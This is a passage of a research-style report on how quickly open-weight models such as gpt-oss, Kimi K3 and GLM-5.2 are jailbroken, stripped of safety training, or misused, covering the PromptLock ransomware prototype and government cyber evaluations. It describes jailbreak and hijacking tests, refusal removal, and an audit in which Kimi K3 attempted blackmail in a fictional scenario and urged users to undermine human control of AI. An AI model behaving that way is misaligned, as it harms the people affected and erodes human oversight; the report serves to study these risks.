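Roe, Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago ran one of the early independent tests, spending about 15 hours on gpt-oss-20b. They judged it "exceptionally robust" to jailbreaks that work through ordinary prompts. A jailbreak they designed for this model still succeeded on about 85% of harmful requests when they could retry with different wordings. Their post is undated and may have been published much earlier, but it was online by 28 September, 54 days after the weights were released, when it was consulted for *Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger's Compliance, and More* (2025), another report on gpt-oss-20b.

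Fifty-six days after OpenAI released the gpt-oss weights, NIST published CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation, which included gpt-oss among the comparison models. When jailbroken, the American models complied with 5–12% of harmful requests, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, still seemed fairly resistant to jailbreaks a year later. In the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (October 2026), jailbreaks raised its share of unsafe answers by 3.3 percentage points, compared with an average of 7.6 points for all the systems tested. This increase does not show how often the model gave unsafe answers without a jailbreak.

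### PromptLock

On 27 August 2025, 22 days after the weights came out, the security company ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered PromptLock, a new kind of ransomware. Ransomware is malicious software that locks or steals a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. It normally contains its harmful code, but PromptLock contained written instructions that gpt-oss-20b turned into code during the attack. ESET found the program on VirusTotal, a website where people upload files for antivirus programs to check.

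ESET called PromptLock the first known AI-powered ransomware. It also said on its news site, WeLiveSecurity (2025), that it had not seen the program in real attacks and thought it was a proof of concept or unfinished work.

PromptLock turned out to be the work of researchers at New York University, who built it to find out whether a language model could run a ransomware attack without a human operator (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025, *Ransomware 3.0*). Md Raz, the lead author, said the team had uploaded the program to VirusTotal during final testing and ESET had found it without knowing where it came from, according to CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*. ESET added the academic origin to its report on 3 September, a week after the announcement, but stood by the description "first known case".

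Raz and colleagues tested the prototype in a controlled setting and assumed that the attacker had already got into the victim's computer. They left out the parts of a real attack that involve spreading through a network, evading security software and negotiating a ransom.

It is still useful evidence about open-weight models. Raz and colleagues tested only such models, partly because providers of hosted models block ransomware requests and may suspend the account. They also wanted to show that anyone with ordinary hardware could run the attack without a provider. They used neither a jailbreak nor a stripped copy. The models refused some tasks, but the researchers could still run the attack from start to finish. For some kinds of misuse, then, an attacker can use the model on the day its weights appear, without waiting for a stripped copy. OpenAI's worst-case study tested whether a fine-tuned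 gpt-oss-120b could solve difficult hacking problems, whereas PromptLock used the smaller model for simpler work such as searching and encrypting files. The OpenAI study therefore did not directly address this kind of misuse.

### Counting "first misuse"

In a list of first misuses compiled from August 2025 headlines, the delay for gpt-oss would have been 22 days. Whether that figure is right depends on what the list is meant to count.

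| Event counted | Date | Days after weights |
|---|---|---|
| First reported jailbreak | By 7 August | At most 2 |
| First report of malware using gpt-oss | 27 August | 22 |
| First attack on a real victim | Not established by PromptLock | Unknown |

Only an attack on a real victim is misuse in the ordinary sense. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, makes a similar distinction in its public record of AI incidents. Its entry *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025) classifies PromptLock as a hazard, meaning something that could plausibly lead to harm, rather than an incident. An AI system wrote at least part of the entry, but the classification fits the facts.

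A count of first misuse should therefore include only cases where the target had not agreed to take part, and should use the date of the attack where it is known. An entry based on a malware sample should stay provisional until someone identifies who made it and why. ESET's correction took only a week, but the confusion lasted longer. *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*, published later by NYU's Tandon School of Engineering, says that ESET mistook PromptLock for an active threat, although ESET had said from the start that the malware appeared to be a proof of concept.

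Without PromptLock on the list, the date of first misuse is unknown. In the same month, according to CyberScoop, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its hosted model, Claude, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. Anthropic could investigate because the criminal was using its service rather than a downloaded model.

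## Copies with safety training removed: the record on Hugging Face

The hundreds of stripped copies of gpt-oss are a small share of the models without safeguards on Hugging Face. Three studies have counted such models, with totals from 8,608 to 12,360, and all three found rapid growth. None reports how long after a model's release stripped copies appear, so the evidence on speed comes from individual cases.

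### Three counts

10a Labs searched Hugging Face in English, Chinese and Japanese for words that suggest missing safeguards, and went through everything that 15 prolific uploaders had posted. It found 17,727 candidate repositories (the pages where people post a model's files), dating from January 2024 to early March 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted them, without a human check, and rejected 30% as false matches, leaving 12,360. Of these, 3,471 were originals, meaning released models from which someone had deliberately removed the refusals. Another 8,164, or about 2.4 per original on average, were compressed copies, which need less memory and so run on ordinary computers. The rest were 547 merges, which combine the weights of several models, and 178 datasets.

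*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) searched Hugging Face with 18 terms and found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts by 9 September 2025. The study also put 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models, which complied with 80.0% of them on average, and to 5 unmodified models, which complied with 19.2%. For plainly harmful instructions, such as writing a phishing script, compliance rose from almost zero to more than 75%. 10a Labs quotes a lower overall figure for modified models, 74.1%, from the study's September preprint.

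GPT-5 graded these answers too, but this time Sokhansanj checked a sample of 300 by hand and agreed with it 99.7% of the time on whether the model had complied. Llama 3.3, tried as an alternative grader, agreed only 68% of the time, so the choice of grader can greatly change the result. The 80% figure describes the 20 models and may not hold for all 8,608, because the selection favoured large, recent models. Some requests were "unsafe" only under Chinese regulation, such as one for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty.

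*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the relationships between models to identify uncensored ones. The researchers collected 17,104 models and mapped which other models and training datasets each one was derived from. They labelled 1,218 models as uncensored and another 1,218 as safety-trained, and a program inferred the status of the rest. The program could identify an uncensored model that had no useful description if, for example, its parent was uncensored. By July 2025 it had identified 11,598 uncensored models. The researchers tested 84 of these with 55 harmful requests and concluded that all 84 were uncensored, although on average they answered only 69% of the requests, compared with 23% for 22 safety-trained models.

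### Why the totals differ

| | Lin and colleagues | Sokhansanj | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | March 2022 to July 2025 | Up to 9 September 2025 | January 2024 to early March 2026 |
| Total | 11,598 | 8,608 | 12,360 |
| Compressed or repackaged for home computers | 8,647 | At least 4,609 | 8,164 |
| Everything else | 2,951 | At most 3,999 | 4,196 |

Much of each total consists of the same models in different file formats. Without these duplicates, the three counts are much closer, at roughly 3,000 to 4,200.

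The studies also disagree about which models to count. Lin and colleagues include any model without safeguards, even if it never had them. Their most downloaded entry, with almost 20 million downloads, is the first release of Mistral 7B, which had no safety training. Sokhansanj's search terms include "roleplay", which brings in models trained to write fiction whether or not anyone removed their refusals. 10a Labs counts a model as an original only if someone deliberately removed its safeguards. Its count of 3,471 is therefore the best available estimate of how often people have removed a model's safeguards and published the result, despite the unchecked classifier.

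These counts also don't show how many of the models are dangerous. Lin and colleagues searched the descriptions for advertised strengths and found 3,446 models advertising sexual role-play and 413 advertising offensive cybersecurity. The descriptions may be wrong or incomplete, but most uploaders were evidently not advertising help with hacking.

### Growth since 2023

According to 10a Labs, uploaders published about 89 originals a month for 22 months, then about 338 a month for the next four and a half. The rate rose in November 2025, soon after the release of a free tool that automates the removal of safety training. Uploaders used the tool for 132 originals that month, more than half the total, and for 54% of new originals in early 2026. The number of accounts that had published an original rose from roughly 640 to at least 1,055.

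The tool seems to explain most but not all of the increase. If it was used for about 55% of the 338 originals a month, other methods still produced about 150 a month, well above the earlier average of 89. This split is rough because a fifth of the originals don't include information about the method, and some of the tool's users would have succeeded with another method.

The average of 89 a month also doesn't show any earlier growth. Lin and colleagues found that new entries, including compressed copies, rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. Sokhansanj found that growth was fastest in late 2024 and then slowed, and links the slowdown to a shortage of notable new models to modify. 10a Labs puts the peak for all uploads at 879 to 1,077 a month in early 2026, not far above Lin and colleagues' figure for a year earlier. The definitions differ too much for an exact comparison, but the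 total number of files may have grown much less steeply than the number of originals.

WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a story from the US broadcaster NPR, reports that more than 6,000 Hugging Face models are labelled as products of one technique for removing safety training, up from about 600 in 2024. Part of that rise may come from uploaders switching to this technique from older ones.

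### How soon a stripped copy appears

The monthly total could quadruple without stripped copies of new models appearing any sooner after release, because uploaders can also strip models that came out long ago. 10a Labs found one account that had used the automated tool on models from 72 families in 79 days, and many of those models had probably been available for months.

No systematic measurement of the delay between a model's release and the removal of its safety training seems to have been published. 10a Labs recorded the date of every repository, so it could have compared the dates of the originals with the release dates of the weights they came from, but it reports no such comparison. Sokhansanj noticed that uploads rose after major releases, including Llama 2 in July 2023, but monthly totals can't give a delay in days.

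Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model with about 27 billion parameters, is an example with a clear timeline. The dates come from EnGenious' *Qwen 3.8 Launched Friday. By Monday, It Had No Guardrails Left* (2026).

| Date in August 2026 | Event | Days after weights |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Alibaba announces the model | −11 |
| 14 | Alibaba publishes the weights | 0 |
| 15 | An uploader publishes a stripped copy | 1 |
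| 16 | A version for home computers follows | 2 |
| 17 | The first stripped copy reaches 4,285 downloads | 3 |

A copy of the model with its safety training removed was posted within a day of release, and perhaps sooner, since EnGenious may have missed an earlier copy. By 17 August, a set of jailbreak prompts for the same model was also available.

EnGenious sells audits of AI systems, so it has an interest in making safeguards look fragile. Its post also says that a stripped copy of a strong open-weight model usually appears within a week, but gives no data. The Qwen case shows how quickly a stripped copy can appear, but it attracted attention because it was fast, so it is a poor guide to how long this usually takes. Sokhansanj points out that the download count can exceed the number of people downloading a model, because someone who runs it on several rented machines may download it each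 time.

When a copy with safety training removed appears within a day of the weights' release, an evaluator who first gets access on release day can't realistically publish before it. The quickest outside result on DeepSeek's R1 took seven days.

### Size, demand and lost quality

Removing a model's refusals now takes little money or skill. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that it used to take a senior employee at a leading AI laboratory, but that a person with a $400 laptop can now do it. NPR reports that it can take a few minutes. Sokhansanj cites a team that removed most of the protections from a 70-billion-parameter model in 2024 for less than $200.

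A $400 laptop is enough only for small models, but these make up much of the supply. 10a Labs found that 41% of its entries had between 3 and 8 billion parameters. The most common size in Sokhansanj's data was about 8 billion, and a model that size takes up about 16 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming graphics card. Small models are easy to strip of safety training and easy to run, so stripped copies of them probably appear sooner. Small models also know less, and Dombrowski and colleagues found that the danger from models without safeguards rose with size. A count of repositories therefore gives a lot of weight to the least dangerous models.

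People do remove the safety training from very large models. In November 2026, an uploader was advertising an "unrestricted" version of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 on Hugging Face, and there is also a stripped copy of the earlier Kimi K3. But few people own the hardware to run such a model, and the removal may not work as well. *Guardrails Under Test*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy at West Point, calls the process uncertain for the largest models and says it often makes them perform worse.

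Evidence from smaller models, most of it weak, suggests little loss of quality. The uploader of the stripped Qwen3.8-27B reported that refusals on one set of harmful requests fell from 99% to zero, while general ability stayed within 1.3 points of the original. Sokhansanj found that 2.6% of the modified models' answers were nonsense and 0.6% were errors, while the unmodified models produced no errors. Sokhansanj concludes that models can be made to comply without losing ability, but the test used only unsafe requests and graded whether the model complied, so it could not show whether the models had become worse at ordinary work.

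Model size made no clear difference to compliance in Sokhansanj's test. One model with 14 billion parameters complied more often than many larger ones. The largest models Sokhansanj tested had 70 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest open-weight models of 2026, so this result does not contradict the Combating Terrorism Center.

Demand probably also affects speed, because uploaders mostly strip safety training from models that people already use. Alibaba's Qwen family made up 16.6% of the repositories in Sokhansanj's study before March 2025 and 32.1% afterwards, as Qwen became more popular around the world. One of the largest suppliers of compressed copies takes requests from the public and has had about 3,000 discussions with users about them.

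By contrast, the figure for Microsoft's Phi models fell from 3.5% to 1.4%, even though Microsoft kept releasing new versions. Sokhansanj suggests that Phi's safeguards may be harder to remove. Lower demand for versions without safeguards could also explain the drop, and the study did not test which explanation is right.

### What Hugging Face allows

It is unclear whether Hugging Face's content policy allows copies with safety training removed. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article on the news site Transformer, reports that the policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Clear violations are "subject to immediate action", according to the policy text quoted in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. But a model that has had its refusals removed was not necessarily designed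 for any of the prohibited purposes. Schwartz told NPR that such models have legitimate uses in cybersecurity research and in catching criminals.

Hugging Face has been inconsistent in removing these models. Stokel-Walker found that in July 2026 it hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. In early October the company took down a stripped version of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for cyberattacks. Another stripped GLM-5.3 from the same uploader was still there in November, although users had to accept conditions before downloading it. A version from a different account was also still there, and its creators said they had tested it by having it write working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one such model and left others.

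One reason may be that Hugging Face's moderators, who may delete a model, depend on reports from users, as Lin and colleagues write. They also found a "Not For All Audiences" tag on 1,916 of their uncensored models (16.5%) and took it as a sign that Hugging Face had identified a violation. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* instead describes the tag as a way to help people avoid violent and sexual content they did not ask for. If the tag is used that way, the 16.5% figure is weak evidence about enforcement.

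Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering the modified models to everyone is different. The developer of the automated tool sees this as a question of power, telling NPR that a "very small set of entities" now decides what AI may say. The two are partly talking about different users, since Woodward is concerned about casual misusers. A takedown could stop them only if no other copy is easy to find.

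### Why a takedown leaves copies behind

Other copies are usually easy to find. 10a Labs traced about 1,800 compressed copies to the 192 originals of a single uploader. Other accounts made all of these copies, so they would stay up if Hugging Face deleted that uploader's account. The people who strip the models and the people who make the copies are mostly different. Only 24% of those who had published an original had also published compressed copies, and 10a Labs saw no sign that the two groups coordinate.

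Lin and colleagues searched five other platforms for the uncensored models they had identified on Hugging Face, and found 3,826 of them, or 33%, on at least one. Most were on two platforms, OpenCSG and ModelScope. The researchers matched models by name and author, so they would have missed renamed copies. They would also have missed copies on private machines.

A ban on some image generators failed in this way. After payment companies pressured it, the sharing site Civitai banned models designed to recreate real people's likenesses. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face.

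The strongest reason to think takedowns could still have an effect is that a few accounts supply most of the files. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies in 10a Labs' survey, and the top five accounts in Sokhansanj's data received 60.6% of all downloads. Removing those accounts would affect far more files than pursuing over a thousand separate uploaders, 61% of whom had published only one stripped model.

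Compressed copies made up 47.5% of the repositories Sokhansanj studied but only 10.1% of the downloads, so their number may overstate their importance. However, Hugging Face's figures don't include downloads from elsewhere. 10a Labs examined 1,643 applications built on uncensored models and classed a quarter of the applications as explicitly malicious. Of all 1,643, 43% mentioned Ollama, a separate service for running models on one's own computer, and only 14% mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face.

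One of the three big accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 compressed copies. 10a Labs says that copies of these persist elsewhere but does not report how many it found. It also did not measure whether downloads of the same models fell after the account disappeared, which would directly test whether the removal had any effect. The maker of the tool that strips safety training told NPR that work was under way to keep the tool available if platforms start taking stripped models down.

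## Kimi K3: a government evaluation before the weights, July 2026

Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Fortune (2026) called Kimi K3 the largest open-weight language model yet. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI jointly tested its hacking ability and published the results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The evaluation delay (E) was 7 days and the hold (H) was 11, so the results came out four days before the weights.

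| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after hosted launch | Days after weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Moonshot opens hosted access | 0 | −11 |
| 23 July | UK AISI and CAISI publish their evaluation | 7 | −4 |
| 27 July | Moonshot publishes the weights | 11 | 0 |
| By 2 August | A page offers a stripped copy | At most 17 | At most 6 |
| 10 August | A lone researcher publishes a safety audit | 25 | 14 |
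| By 19 August | A security company publishes a second cyber evaluation | At most 34 | At most 23 |

KELA's first results on DeepSeek's R1 had also taken seven days, but there was no hold, so they came after the weights were released. The two governments were no faster than KELA, but they finished before the release because Moonshot held back K3's weights.

There is no sign that Moonshot planned the hold for outside testing. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On Kimi K3* that the company did not submit the model for the White House's voluntary 30-day review, so government testers probably had to start on launch day. The review could have given them up to 30 more days.

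It is unclear whether the stripped copy offered by 2 August works. If it does, it appeared no more than six days after the weights were published. If Moonshot had published the weights on 16 July, the same delay would have put the copy online by 22 July, a day before the government report.

### From a known flaw to a working attack

The first test, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model a known software flaw and measures how far the model gets towards building an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw. The 41 tasks involve recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. According to TechInformed, the benchmark gives credit for 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code they choose on the target.

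| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Strongest US models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Tasks with arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in the simulated network attack | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

GLM-5.2, from Z.AI, had been the most capable open-weight model at hacking in June. Kimi K3 beat it on ExploitBench with a score of 32%, but all its credit came from stages before taking over the browser engine. Kimi K3 did not complete that final, most dangerous stage in any of the 41 tasks, so its gap with the US models was wider there than the overall scores suggest. It might still succeed occasionally, since a model with a 7% chance on each task would fail all 41 about one time in twenty.

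Kimi K3's weakness here is odd, because the model came close to the best US models at ordinary programming. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that the cause may be its training data. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so such answers would contain little about exploits. Nobody has tested this explanation, but if it is right, Moonshot or another developer might close much of the gap by training the model directly on hacking tasks.

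### The simulated network attack

In the second test, called The Last Ones, the model attacks a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The evaluators give it initial access, and it then has to complete a 32-step attack that includes stealing passwords, moving between machines and tampering with the company's software supply chain, and ends with stealing data. UK AISI and CAISI estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each attempt had a limit of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

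Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, which The Decoder describes as halfway. TechInformed points out that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so the model had probably done less than half the work.

Kimi K3 finished the whole chain in one of its ten attempts. Four hosted models had done so in earlier tests, the best two in six and seven attempts out of ten. With only ten attempts, one success is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. Even a low rate could be useful to someone who can try again. At 10% per attempt, ten independent attempts would produce at least one success about 65% of the time.

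A real network would be harder to attack repeatedly, because failed attempts can alert its defenders. The simulated network had no defenders, did not penalise actions that would set off alarms, and contained a route its designers had deliberately included. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

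Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks in either test. The evaluators had switched off the US models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the table compares what the models can do, not what the public can get from them. The public versions of the US models have those safeguards on, so Kimi K3 may have been more useful to some criminals even though it was less capable.

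### What the first evaluation left out

UK AISI and CAISI called their results preliminary. They ran only some of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. That estimate therefore has a wider margin of error than their estimates for the other models, which they based on more tests.

Testing the hosted version probably mattered less for hacking than it would have for other subjects, because the safeguards had not interfered and removing them would probably have changed little. Further training for hacking might have raised the scores, but nobody outside Moonshot could try it on Kimi K3 before 27 July. OpenAI found that such training barely helped gpt-oss, though that was a much smaller model. Better tools might also have raised the scores. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight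 Models on Cyber?*, UK AISI acknowledges that its tests of two earlier open-weight models probably understated their abilities slightly, because it had not tuned its setup to them.

The evaluation did not cover biology. Mowshowitz was concerned that nobody runs standard tests of biological risk on open-weight models. He noted that Kimi K3 had done better than GPT-5.5 on GeneBench-Pro, which tests judgement in computational biology, and that no earlier open-weight model had come close. A strong score on that benchmark is a good reason to test whether a model can help make a weapon, which the benchmark itself does not measure.

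Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the company's page for the model, gives scores on more than 40 benchmarks for reasoning, programming, office work and vision, but none for safety. It does report how often competing models refused tasks in an in-house programming test that includes some security work. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10 of the 80 tasks.

### The four days before the weights

Moonshot released the weights on the promised date. Two days after the government report, Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3* (2026) page was still counting down to the release, with 230 people on the waiting list. There is no public sign that Moonshot responded to the findings before 27 July, or that Hugging Face or any other host reconsidered.

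In Washington the discussion was mostly about other issues. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that an official accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips and copying from US models. The administration was also reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models, according to *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (Chatham House, 2026), published on 24 July. Chatham House argued that a ban would hurt American start-ups without making anyone safer, and that governments should be asking what a model can do instead of arguing about who may have it. The debate over bans was still going on the day after the weights came out (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*).

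One likely reason for the lack of response is that the comparison with US models was reassuring. The headline of Shen (2026), *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, summarizes it fairly. But Kimi K3 was also the best open-weight model at hacking that the two institutes had tested, and its safeguards had not stopped it from trying. OpenAI had set out the questions that its tests of gpt-oss had to answer, but neither government had announced what result would justify delaying Kimi K3, and neither had an obvious way to make a company in Beijing wait. The case therefore can't show whether a more alarming report would have stopped the release.

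Defenders had only four days to act on the warning, which is not long. UK AISI thinks of the lag between hosted and open-weight models as time to prepare, and for organisations with weak security the useful preparation is mostly basic work such as installing updates and limiting access. Some organisations may have acted privately, but no documented case has come to light.

### Who could run a 1.56-terabyte model

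Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), nearly 20 times the memory of the single processor that can run gpt-oss-120b. Moonshot had already compressed most of the parameters to about four bits, or half a byte, each. At half a byte each, 2.8 trillion parameters come to 1.4 terabytes. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token, which reduces calculation but not storage, because the next token may need different ones. Moonshot recommends 64 processors, which are out of reach for most individuals.

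Hosting companies removed most of that obstacle immediately. On 27 July, Willison found seven providers offering Kimi K3 through OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to many companies' models. Most charged Moonshot's own price of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written.

Releasing the weights may have made the model easier to get. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot had stopped accepting new subscribers within days of the launch because it had run out of computing power. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, told the magazine that publishing the weights lets a developer use computing capacity that other companies have already paid for.

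Hosting companies can still watch for abuse and close accounts, but each decides for itself what to block. The licence gives Moonshot some control over large providers, since a hosting business needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if its corporate group takes in more than $20 million over 12 months. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* describes these terms as commercial obligations, and they do not set safety conditions.

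Kimi K3's size is still an obstacle to using a copy stripped of its refusals. The user has to find a provider willing to host the modified model or rent a large group of processors. A casual misuser would probably choose a smaller model, such as the stripped Qwen3.8-27B. A well-funded criminal group or a government could afford to run Kimi K3.

### What later evaluations added

The first broad safety audit, *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), came out 14 days after the weights. Ajay Agarwal tested Kimi K3 both on Moonshot's service, with reasoning and the company's filter on, and on another provider's servers, using the official weights without reasoning or a filter.

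| Measure | Moonshot's service | Official weights on another host |
|---|---|---|
| Refused harmless requests | 70% | 4% |
| Refused unsafe requests | 98% | 86.5% |
| Attempted blackmail in a fictional scenario | 4% | 22–26% |
| Tried to persuade users to undermine human control of AI | 7% | 95% |

The filter and reasoning both changed between the columns, so the audit cannot separate their effects. The refusal figures are the exception, because Agarwal could see the filter at work. Moonshot's service returned empty answers to 93% of a set of multiple-choice questions on weapons-relevant biology. On the other host, the model answered the questions and got 88.9% right, compared with 86.7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A biology test on Moonshot's service would have measured little except the filter, which does not come with the downloaded weights.

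It is unclear whether evaluators would have encountered the same filter in July. Before the weights came out, Mowshowitz relayed reports that Kimi K3 had no biology safeguards. Moonshot may have added the filter later or applied it to only some ways of accessing the service.

The audit is weaker evidence than the government tests. Agarwal worked alone and asked single questions without letting the model use tools, and the refusal figures in his appendix do not match those in the main text. He asked Moonshot for a response on 6 August and had not received one when he published.

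The security company Irregular ran the weights on its own machines and reported the results in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, which is undated but was online by 19 August. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to complete any challenge in CyScenarioBench, a set of long, multi-stage attacks. The first publicly evaluated models to do so were hosted models, in early 2026. In harder tests that required finding new flaws in real software, Kimi K3 made progress but had no verified success.

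Irregular published no overall scores, so its results are hard to compare in detail with the government's. But both found Kimi K3 better at hacking than GLM-5.2 and worse than the leading hosted models, and a week of testing on a hosted service had been enough to get that ranking right.

Neither Agarwal nor Irregular reported testing a version trained further to do harm. UK AISI had said it would run its usual cyber tests on Kimi K3 once the weights were public, but it does not appear to have published the results. In their joint report, updated on 12 August, the institutes still call their findings preliminary.

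### Moonshot's next release

Moonshot changed its approach to hacking with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched on 24 October. The company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data and later training exercises, while trying to keep the model's general programming ability, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). It again opened the hosted service first and promised the weights by 4 November. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, praised Moonshot's account of how it measured and reduced the model's ability to write exploits, but pointed out that nobody outside the company could check its figures until the weights were out.

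Nothing shows that the July evaluation led to this change. Chinese officials had proposed export controls on AI hacking tools the week before, which gave Moonshot another reason to be careful. The company said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If that frontier includes hosted models, Kimi K3 would have met that standard in July, because the leading US models were already well ahead of it.

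One security researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes doubted that a developer could remove a model's hacking ability without making the model worse at programming, since both depend on reasoning about code. OpenAI had tried something similar with biology when it filtered gpt-oss's training data, and found that this made little difference.

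## GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3: the same developer without and with a delay

Z.AI gave safety as its reason for holding back the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026, whereas Moonshot did not plan Kimi K3's hold around outside testing. Two months earlier, Z.AI had released GLM-5.2 with almost no delay. The two models share a base model, and Z.AI attributes GLM-5.3's gains to further training after the main run, according to TechNode (2026). Comparing the releases shows how Z.AI treated a similar model that it thought was more dangerous. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the hold, because GLM-5.3 was also much better at hacking, which gave evaluators more reason to test it.

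GLM-5.2 did have a short hold. *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* (Lambert, 2026) notes that Z.AI opened the model to paying members of its coding plan on Saturday 13 June. SemiAnalysis dates the Hugging Face repository to 16 June, which is also the release date CAISI gives, so H was 3 days. There is no sign that Z.AI used those days for outside safety tests. Lambert suspected that the company chose the unusual weekend launch to take advantage of a controversy about its American rival Anthropic.

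### Outside tests of GLM-5.2

Two security companies, Semgrep and Graphistry, had results within nine days of the weights' release. Government institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan followed, as did SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks. UK AISI's post is undated, but it mentions the upcoming release of Kimi K3's weights, which places it between 16 and 27 July.

| Published in 2026 | Days after weights | Tester | Subject |
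|---|---|---|---|
| By 25 June | At most 9 | Semgrep, Graphistry | Finding flaws, investigating attacks |
| 17 July | 31 | CAISI | General ability, hacking, safeguards, hijacking |
| 16–27 July | 30–41 | UK AISI | Hacking |
| Early August | About 50 | SaferAI | Hacking, biology, refusals |
| 2 October | 108 | Japan's AI Safety Institute | Building attacks from known flaws |

Semgrep had GLM-5.2 look for a common web flaw that lets one user open another user's records. The model scored 39% on F1, a measure that combines the share of real flaws a tool finds with the share of its reports that are correct. Anthropic's coding program, Claude Code, scored 37% and 28% in two configurations. In Graphistry's test, GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 challenges, the most of any open-weight model. According to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*, each company's own product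 did better. Semgrep's scored 53–61%, and Graphistry's, combined with Claude Opus, solved 35 of 59 challenges. The companies therefore had a commercial interest in showing that tools matter as much as models, though the scores support that claim.

These tests measured capabilities, and the early evidence about safeguards came from people trying to get past them. Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint told Axios, in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, that users of Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2 for hacking. He said this about three weeks before CAISI published the first government results on the model's safeguards. Baker also said that much of the AI-written malware seen in real attacks was still poor, and that most criminals lacked the skill to use AI on a large scale.

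### How CAISI's 31 days divide

CAISI (2026) completed its assessment on 8 July, 22 days after the weights were released, and published it on 17 July. Nine of the 31 days between the two releases came after CAISI had finished the assessment. The full report is dated 8 July but quotes Z.AI's market value as of 17 July, so someone was still updating the text on the day it was published.

As with DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI ran the weights on its own servers without adding any filter. Its results describe the downloaded model and may not match the behaviour of Z.AI's hosted service.

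Whether GLM-5.2 refused to help with hacking depended on how CAISI put the request. The model refused most of the 30 questions CAISI wrote with a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It still refused most when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which tended to make the answers less detailed. CAISI also gave it 10 tasks from ExploitBench, the test of building attacks on Chrome's code engine, which ask for a working attack without stating a criminal purpose. GLM-5.2 never refused these, even over as many as 300 messages per task.

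In biology, GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive questions than the other Chinese models but many more than the American ones, and in more detail. CAISI measured whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the details were correct. The results therefore show weaker safeguards, but not that the answers would have helped anyone make a weapon.

GLM-5.2 did better in the hijacking tests. CAISI tried the best of 31 publicly known attacks, hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none hijacked the model. CAISI then used an automated system to develop new attacks. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models did, but not for as long as the American hosted models. This comparison covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering the attack, so it is weaker evidence than the test with public attacks.

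In 22 days of work, CAISI tested the model's capabilities and its resistance to jailbreaks. It had the weights and could also have tested the model with its refusals removed, but it didn't. It describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

### SaferAI's zero refusals

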